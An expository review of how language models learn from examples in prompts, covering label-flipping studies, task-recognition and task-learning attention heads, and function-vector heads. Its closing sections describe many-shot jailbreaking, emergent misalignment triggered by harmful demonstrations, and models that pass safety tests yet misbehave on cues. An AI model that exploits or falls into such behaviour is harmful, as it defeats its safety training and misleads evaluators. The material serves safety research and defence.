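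Larger models also made better use of additional examples. On SuperGLUE, the smallest model's score fell from 54.4 with one example to 50.2 with 32, while the largest model's rose from 68.9 to 73.2.

### Labels that contradict what the model knows

A model can do well on a prompt with correct examples without learning from them, since it may already know the task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by swapping the labels in the examples, so that a glowing review might be labeled "negative". They still scored the final answer against the correct label, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50% on a two-label task, and one that ignores them should do as well as before.

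Small models hardly changed their answers when the example labels were swapped. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them swapped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was close to chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. On hate-speech detection, the jump came between 8 and 62 billion. On several easier tests, even small models beat chance.

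Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with model size. The PaLM results are the best evidence because the three models had the same training data and procedure. Comparisons between model families are less convincing. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance when labels were swapped, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002.

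Later results suggest a less sharp divide. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), whose experiments included LLaMA and Falcon models, reports that swapping the labels usually made performance significantly worse when a model could do the task with normal labels. The labels therefore affect the model's predictions, but it may not follow them fully. A fall in accuracy from 85% to 60%, for example, would be significant but far from a reversal.

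### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two skills that ordinary few-shot prompts combine. Task recognition means identifying which familiar task the prompt calls for and then relying on prior knowledge. It needs only the kinds of input and label in the examples, not their pairing. Task learning means picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels.

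| Setting | Labels in the examples | Skill it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Both |
| Random | Chosen at random from the real labels | Recognition |
| Abstract | Arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently | Learning |

The abstract setting also omitted the instructions. Each prompt used a new assignment of symbols, because models already associate some symbols with particular answers, such as "0" with "negative".

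Across 16 classification datasets, the accuracy of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models stayed roughly flat from 350 million to 175 billion parameters when the examples in the prompt had random labels. Even at 350 million parameters, with eight examples, GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 percentage points and OPT by about 5.

Accuracy with abstract labels rose with model size. Small models benefited little from additional examples, while OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with gold labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but remained below its gold-label accuracy. The rise was steeper for classifying sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

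This helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm. Most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the performance gap between gold and random labels grows with model size. The largest GPT-3 learned arbitrary labels but could not reverse familiar ones, which shows that reversal is harder.

Task learning may not be fully distinct from task recognition, however. A model that learns to write "7" for positive reviews already knows what a positive review is, so it may only be giving a new name to a familiar category. Pan and colleagues accept that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, and they tested only classification.

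In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two skills also compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. Their adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters. Some of the advantage of larger models may therefore come from balancing the two skills better, although this result doesn't show how they would do so.

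### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* links the two skills to individual attention heads, mainly in Llama-3-8B. To calculate logits, a model compares its final residual stream with a fixed vector for each vocabulary entry. The vectors for a task's labels span a small subspace. If a head writes a at the last token, and u stands for a label's vector, the two scores are

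recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the label subspace

learning score = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by the recognition score

Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is the correct label. A head that writes (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of zero, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 0) has a lower recognition score of 1.4 but a learning score of 1.4, the highest possible here.

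Removing the two groups of heads had different effects. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label, but often the wrong one. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left no pairing to learn, removing the learning heads made almost no difference.

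Token induction heads mostly belong with the recognition heads. The top 10% of heads by induction score ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, and removing them mainly stopped the model from giving valid labels. If Pan and colleagues are right that recognition barely improves with model size, induction heads, which mainly support recognition, would be a poor explanation for why larger models learn better in context.

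FV heads are harder to categorize. Adding the recognition heads' outputs to prompts without examples raised classification accuracy to about its few-shot level, so the researchers think task vectors come mainly from recognition. But the learning heads' outputs worked better for writing a film review with a given sentiment. FV scores also seem closer to learning, at least for classification, because the shuffled prompts used to calculate them already show which labels are possible.

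The distinction is blurry for antonyms, because "give the opposite" is both a familiar task and the rule that connects each input with its answer. Yin and Steinhardt also reported very little overlap between induction and FV heads, although the study cites them as finding a strong overlap. The study's six models have 3 to 34 billion parameters, but its main results don't show whether either kind of head gets stronger with size.

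### What an explanation needs

If FV heads explain why larger models learn better from examples, three things should be true:

1. The heads' combined contribution grows with model size.
2. Removing them removes the extra benefit that larger models get from examples, and not just some of their accuracy.
3. Strengthening them in a smaller model makes it learn better from examples.

A larger drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't establish the second point. In a hypothetical case, a researcher removes the FV heads from two models and measures their accuracy with ten examples.

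| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, no examples | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Intact, ten examples | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gain from examples | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| FV heads removed, ten examples | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The large model loses 0.30 and the small one 0.10, which seems to show that the heads explain the large model's advantage. But the researcher also needs to test both models without examples after removing the heads. Here are two possible results:

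| What the heads do | No examples, small model | No examples, large model | Remaining gain, small model | Remaining gain, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only when there are examples | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Help with prediction in general | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the heads help only when there are examples, removing them makes the large and small models' gains from examples equal, so the heads account for the large model's extra gain. If they help with prediction in general, removing them leaves both gains unchanged, so they explain none of the extra gain. Accuracy with ten examples is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Olsson and colleagues ran into a related problem when removing other heads seemed to improve token-loss difference by damaging ordinary prediction.

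Yin and Steinhardt measure accuracy with ten examples after ablation, so their results don't directly distinguish these cases. The problem is less serious for tasks with no instruction, where a model without examples can rarely guess what to do. On Todd and colleagues' six tasks, for example, GPT-J scored only 5.5% without examples. Nearly all its few-shot accuracy therefore came from the examples, so a large drop after ablation would mostly be a loss of that gain. Researchers would still need to check whether the larger model keeps its lead once both models have lost their FV heads.

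### The case for the heads

Removing FV heads hurts in-context learning more than removing induction heads does, and this gap widens as models get larger. This is the most direct evidence that FV heads explain why larger models learn better in context. Within each Pythia model, FV scores and few-shot accuracy also rise together through most of training, although accuracy starts improving earlier.

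Function vectors offer some support for this explanation. With no examples in the prompt, they worked better in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J, even on inputs that each model gets right with examples. The larger model's greater knowledge therefore can't fully account for the difference. But the two models come from different families, and the larger model's vector combined more heads.

The link Han and colleagues found between clear task encoding and accuracy is broader evidence. They gave models 12 tasks in two groups. In one, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply an unnamed logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two binary numbers. The inputs within each group looked alike, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

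Their measure, task decodability, works as follows:

1. The researcher records the model's internal state just before the answer for 100 prompts from each task.
2. For each state, the researcher finds the ten most similar states among the rest and predicts the task by majority vote.
3. Task decodability is the share of correct predictions, taken at the layer where it is highest.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for AND and OR prompts formed clear clusters, while those for XOR overlapped with the states for prompts whose answers were random. Patching in the average state for a task raised accuracy by up to about 14% on clearly encoded tasks but by only about 2% on poorly encoded ones.

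However, Han and colleagues compared tasks within each model and didn't test whether larger models have higher decodability. They also found that decodability tracked accuracy in Mamba 8B, a recurrent language model with no attention heads, so clear task encoding doesn't depend on the heads described here. In a small transformer trained on several kinds of regression, three kinds had heavily overlapping representations even though the model performed them well. Han and colleagues suggest that one method could solve all three, in which case separate representations would be unnecessary.

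Their other experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show what decodability leaves out. Each cell gives decodability, then accuracy in per cent with four examples.

| Change to the model or prompt | Parts of speech | Binary operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68, 25.5% | 0.43, 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first ten layers | 0.95, 69.4% | 0.85, 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last ten layers | 0.68, 33.9% | 0.43, 66.3% |
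| Better prompting | 0.97, 34.4% | 0.90, 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers greatly improved both decodability and accuracy, as expected if poor task encoding was limiting the model. But better prompting raised accuracy by only 9 points even though it made the parts of speech almost perfectly decodable, so a model can evidently identify a task and still do it badly.

### Other explanations

Larger models may simply know more. As a rough approximation,

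few-shot accuracy = chance of identifying the task × chance of knowing the answer

Suppose a small and a large model both identify the task 90% of the time. When they do, the small one answers correctly 30% of the time and the large one 80%, so their accuracies are 27% and 72%. If removing FV heads halves the chance of identifying the task, accuracy falls to about 14% and 36%. The large model loses far more accuracy, even though the heads were equally useful for identifying the task in both.

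The explanation that larger models do better because they know more fits the TriviaQA results well but Pan and colleagues' results less well, because accuracy with random labels should then have risen with size too. That accuracy could have stayed flat if random labels also mislead larger models more. Knowledge alone also can't easily explain why large models follow swapped labels, since knowing the right answer should make that harder.

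Another possibility is that large models make better use of the task vector rather than building a better one. Han and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows that a model's later layers can learn to do more with the same task information. Training the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary operations from 26.2% to 66.3% without changing decodability. The experiment changed a single model, so it doesn't show that pretraining a larger model has the same effect.

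Training data could also help explain why larger models learn better in context, especially since varied data matter so much in small networks. Data can't be the complete explanation, because the PaLM models improved with size on the same data. But training can also substitute for size. With "foo" and "bar" labels, instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's performance by 9.6%, almost to the level of the 62-billion-parameter version. In OLMo-7B, task decodability and accuracy rose together as pretraining continued, though the model's size stayed the same. Differences between model families therefore can't be attributed entirely to size.

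Finally, small models often have little accuracy to lose. When GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from a word, its accuracy with examples was 0.11% at 125 million parameters and 67.2% at 175 billion. No ablation could lower the small model's score by more than 0.11 percentage points. On tasks like this, the difference between the effects of removing FV heads and removing induction heads has to be tiny in a small model but can be much larger in a large one.

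It would help to report the share of accuracy each model loses, which is half for both models in the example about knowledge. But low starting accuracy can't explain why large models lose so little when researchers remove their induction heads and leave the FV heads intact, because large models have plenty of accuracy to lose.

### How well the heads meet the requirements

The evidence that FV heads contribute more in larger models is only indirect. Larger models depend on them more, but the scores of individual heads don't rise, perhaps because the same function is spread across more heads. Patching all the FV heads together in models of different sizes would test this.

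Removing FV heads seems to remove much of what a given model gains from examples, at least on tasks that it can't identify without the examples. The published ablations don't show whether it also removes the difference in gain between small and large models, because they lack matching zero-shot results and don't restrict the test to questions that both models can answer.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that stronger heads would make a small model learn better. Adding a function vector to a shuffled prompt mostly restores accuracy that the model could already reach with correct examples. Fine-tuning Llama's early layers greatly raised its accuracy, but it changed much more than the FV heads and may have taught the model the tasks themselves. In small networks, Yang, Lin and colleagues used an extra training objective to produce much stronger task vectors, but performance with ordinary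 examples stayed about the same. Repeated snippets meant to strengthen token induction heads didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy either.

FV heads are therefore a better candidate than token induction heads, but the evidence shows only that larger models rely on them, not that they explain why larger models learn better in context. A fairer test would use models that differ only in size and questions that all of them can answer when told the task. The explanation would be much more convincing if removing the FV heads made the models benefit equally from examples, and strengthening them in the smallest model made it learn more like the largest.

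## Long prompts with many examples, and their safety risks

Most experiments on abstract heads use prompts with ten examples or fewer. Early models had little room for more. GPT-3, for example, could read only 2,048 tokens at once. As *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes, later models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 can read up to 128,000 tokens, enough for hundreds or thousands of examples. Researchers call the use of so many examples in a prompt many-shot learning.

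A longer list of examples gives the model more evidence about the intended task. It can teach a mapping that ten examples leave unclear, but also bring out behaviour that the model's developers trained it to avoid.

### Where more examples stop helping

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal and colleagues, was the first systematic study of prompts with many examples. It reported substantial improvements from hundreds of examples, according to the review in *AdapShot* (2026). *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that the study also found the longest prompt was not always the best. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10 to 100. GPT-4o improved less steadily.

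Later measurements showed more clearly when adding examples stops helping. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better on two mathematics tests with 400 examples than with eight, and no better on a science test with 250. The longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format. The paper suggests keeping many-shot prompts for specific tasks that the model hasn't learned well in training. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model's accuracy rose and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900. A 14-billion-parameter model held up better than a 7-billion-parameter one.

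The kind of task also matters. *AdapShot* cites a study in which models could handle 64,000 tokens of examples when they only had to find similar ones, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to learn from all of them.

Some of the benefit of long prompts may come from a few good examples. In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each example helped Gemini 1.5 Pro on three reasoning tasks. On one task, fewer than 20 of the best examples worked almost as well as all 42. On the other two, accuracy peaked with a small selection and fell when they added the rest.

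Suppose only 5 of 150 available examples are useful. A random selection of 10 has a 30% chance of including at least one of them, and a selection of 75 has a 97% chance. Average accuracy would rise with the number of examples even if the model learned nothing from most of them.

Even a few examples can lower a model's accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three worked solutions with a simple instruction to reason step by step. On a mathematics test, the solutions raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%. Both are small models from recent families. The published many-shot curves mostly come from older models, so the newest models may level off at different points.

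### The power-law account

Accuracy can hide gradual changes, so researchers also track the probability p that the model gives to the answer the examples call for. A common description is a power law in the number of examples n:

−ln p = C · n^(−α) + F

C sets the starting loss, α sets how quickly it falls, and F is the loss that remains however many examples there are. With invented values of C = 4, α = 0.5 and F = 0, one example gives a loss of 4 nats and a probability of 0.02. With 16 examples, the loss is 1 and the probability is 0.37. With 256, the loss is 0.25 and the probability is 0.78.

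If safety training doubles C, the model still reaches the same probability, but only after four times as many examples. Lowering α, by contrast, makes every further example less effective.

### The Bayesian account

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a curve by assuming that the model holds beliefs about which task the prompt represents and updates them after each example. With two possible behaviours, their law is

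p(n) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the behaviour in the examples, and ρ⁻ is that of the alternative. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each behaviour gives to an example like those in the prompt, and K measures how much the model learns from each one. The odds in favour of the demonstrated behaviour after n examples are

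(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) · (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn)

If P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.4 and K is 1, every example doubles the odds. If the behaviour starts with a probability of 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and seven examples make it the more likely of the two. If safety training makes the behaviour a hundred times less likely at the start, with a probability of 0.01%, its odds are 1 to 9,999, and it takes 14 examples, only seven more.

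Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples its estimated posterior probability still approached the maximum. They conclude that tuning changed the prior but not what the model had learned about the behaviour.

This interpretation depends on the Bayesian law being right, but other curves fit about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. The Bayesian law predicted better in small networks trained on artificial data. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that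 language models are Bayesian learners.

### Predicting the point where behaviour switches

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine the two accounts. They let the evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of examples, and add the effect of activation steering, which means pushing the residual stream in a chosen direction. For N examples and a steering strength of m,

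log odds = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

The constant b is the model's starting log odds, a is how strongly steering affects them, and γ and α determine how fast examples add evidence. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The table uses invented values, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering. It compares a model that starts at b = −4 with one that training has lowered to b = −8.

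| Examples | Probability of the behaviour, b = −4 | Probability of the behaviour, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

Doubling the starting resistance moves the switch from 16 examples to 64. Steering that adds 2 to the first model's log odds would move its switch to 4 examples, and subtracting 2 would move it to 36.

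Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted one of five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model's probabilities rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities and at 0.97 with the switching points. But the predictions were for unseen steering strengths, so the test is weaker evidence about whether the formula can predict behaviour in prompts longer than those used to fit it. The formula also describes average behaviour in choices between only two options, and steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

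### Beliefs inside the model

These formulas describe a model's outputs. In their work on task-vector geometry, Yan and colleagues looked for matching quantities in the residual stream. In their small networks, the hidden state for a familiar task was close to a weighted mixture of task vectors, while new tasks relied on a nearly separate set of directions.

The mixture affected the networks' predictions. When Yan and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones, the outputs moved towards the predictions expected from the new mixture. On Markov chains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those expected predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The description failed for sequences with hidden matching brackets, where the network had to track the whole history and no compact summary was enough.

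Most of the 12 pretrained models in the study had shown signs of the same two modes on word tasks. To track how a belief changes, Yan and colleagues used Bigelow and colleagues' persona data. They built task vectors for three personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the model between 0 and 128 statements by one of them, and expressed its hidden state as a mixture of the three vectors. As the number of statements grew, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95, and the other two weights fell to near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly.

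A gradual change of belief should look like this inside the model. But the fit forces the three persona weights to add up to 1, so the starting value of 1/3 only means that no persona stood out. The fit also has no option for the model's usual assistant character. Yan and colleagues didn't change the persona weights in the pretrained models, so it is unclear whether those models use them to choose an answer.

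### Harmful examples

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that including many harmful examples in a prompt can undermine a model's safety training. The effect grew with the number of examples and was often stronger in larger models.

Another risk is that examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour might affect answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned on narrow data such as insecure code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measured it using examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. They used ten sets of eight examples in each of two areas, reckless financial advice and reckless sports advice, and then asked 64 questions, most about other subjects. Another model judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

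The same harmful text appeared either as demonstrations of how an assistant answers or as documents to consult. The table shows how many more answers were misaligned when the text appeared as demonstrations than when it appeared as documents.

| Model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0 for finance, 31.6 for sports, 16.4 for false beliefs |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 for finance, 12.5 for false beliefs |
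| Kimi K2.5 | A weaker effect, for false beliefs |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | No effect |
| Open Qwen and Mistral models | No consistent effect, even with 128 examples |

When the harmful text was presented as documents, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned in the finance and sports tests. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. Exposure to harmful text therefore caused the effect in Gemini only when the model treated the text as behaviour to continue.

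In Gemini, the financial examples caused the most misalignment when the prompt contained two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. This differs from the steady rise in the persona experiments, perhaps because a safety-trained model recognises a long run of harmful advice more easily. The results show no usable trend with model size. The examples had no consistent effect on the open models, mostly because those models refused or became incoherent, and the developers of the affected closed models don't publish the models' sizes.

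### Mitigations and their costs

In the power-law account, a defence can raise the starting loss or flatten the curve. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that earlier work found fine-tuning could only raise the starting loss. It reports that fine-tuning on attempted attacks paired with refusals also flattened the curve substantially. Combining this fine-tuning with the removal of conversation markers from the user's text made attacks less effective while maintaining the model's performance.

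Such training requires access to the model and extra computing power. Defences that filter or add to the prompt need neither, but they may weaken in longer prompts, according to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). That paper proposes adding one fixed safety example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead changes the model's activations as it writes. Its reported tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B used malicious instructions rather than long lists of examples.

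| Mitigation | Reported benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and removing conversation markers | Each added example helps an attack less | Needs access to the model and more training |
| One fixed safety example | Requires no training or access to the weights | Prompt-based defences can weaken in long prompts |
| System message marking the text as untrusted evidence | Misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to 0 of 105 in each test | Liu and colleagues did not test optimised or multi-turn attacks |
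| Activation steering | Substantially restored honesty and helpfulness | Some loss of ability, most with uniform steering |

If Bigelow and colleagues' formula is right, another weakness of fixed-strength steering is that it only delays the switch, because it changes the starting log odds but not the evidence each example adds.

### Whether abstract heads carry these effects

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are direct evidence that function vector (FV) heads matter for few-shot accuracy, but their prompts contain only ten examples. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from each example. They also tested mainly short prompts, though the sum still worked on two tasks with 20 examples in Gemma models. By ten examples, they found, interactions between the examples shifted some attention from later ones to earlier ones, so the last few dominated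 less.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) extracted function vectors from Llama 2 7B with 4 to 10 examples. The vectors became more alike as the number of examples increased, which suggests that they were settling on a stable direction. If so, something other than a change in direction would have to explain improvement from the tenth example to the hundredth. The vector might grow longer while pointing the same way, which cosine similarity can't detect. But a head's attention weights add up to 1, which limits this growth. If ten examples receive half of a head's attention and each new one receives as much as the others, a hundred examples would receive 91%, less than twice as much.

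The evidence on harmful behaviour is weaker still. Bigelow and colleagues steered whole layers and Yan and colleagues measured the whole residual stream, so neither study identifies the heads responsible. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering vectors built from several examples had less effect than those built from a single question when the vectors had the same length. This doesn't support the idea that a longer prompt simply builds a better vector. Liu and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce their effect by steering, and they don't claim to have found an internal mechanism.

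Research on fine-tuning suggests a possible mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data used a small subspace the model already had. Removing that part of the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Harmful examples in a prompt could activate the same subspace, perhaps through FV heads. Testing this would require removing those heads while the prompt contains harmful examples, then checking whether the model keeps its other abilities.

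### What a small, short test could miss

Suppose a developer tests the second model in the table above, with b = −8, using prompts that contain ten examples. The formula gives the unwanted behaviour a probability of 0.8% per test, so there is a 45% chance that it would not appear in a hundred tests. With 100 examples in the prompt, the same model would show the behaviour 88% of the time.

Tests on a smaller model could miss the problem even with a long prompt. Small models are less likely to follow examples that contradict what they know, such as flipped labels, so they may answer safely only because they learned little from the prompt. In Arora and colleagues' artificial task, networks with one or two layers did not learn from examples. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted, so safety training that is enough for a small model may be too little for a large one.

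Testing only very long prompts would also be a mistake, because two to eight examples had the largest effect on Gemini. Tests on one model also don't reliably predict how another will behave, since the same examples had a large effect on Gemini and none on GPT-5.5.

The content of the test matters too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after developers tried to repair models fine-tuned on harmful data, the models could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a question contained cues from that data. The result concerns fine-tuning, but a test of in-context learning could also miss misbehavior if its examples never resemble what users or other software later put in the prompt.
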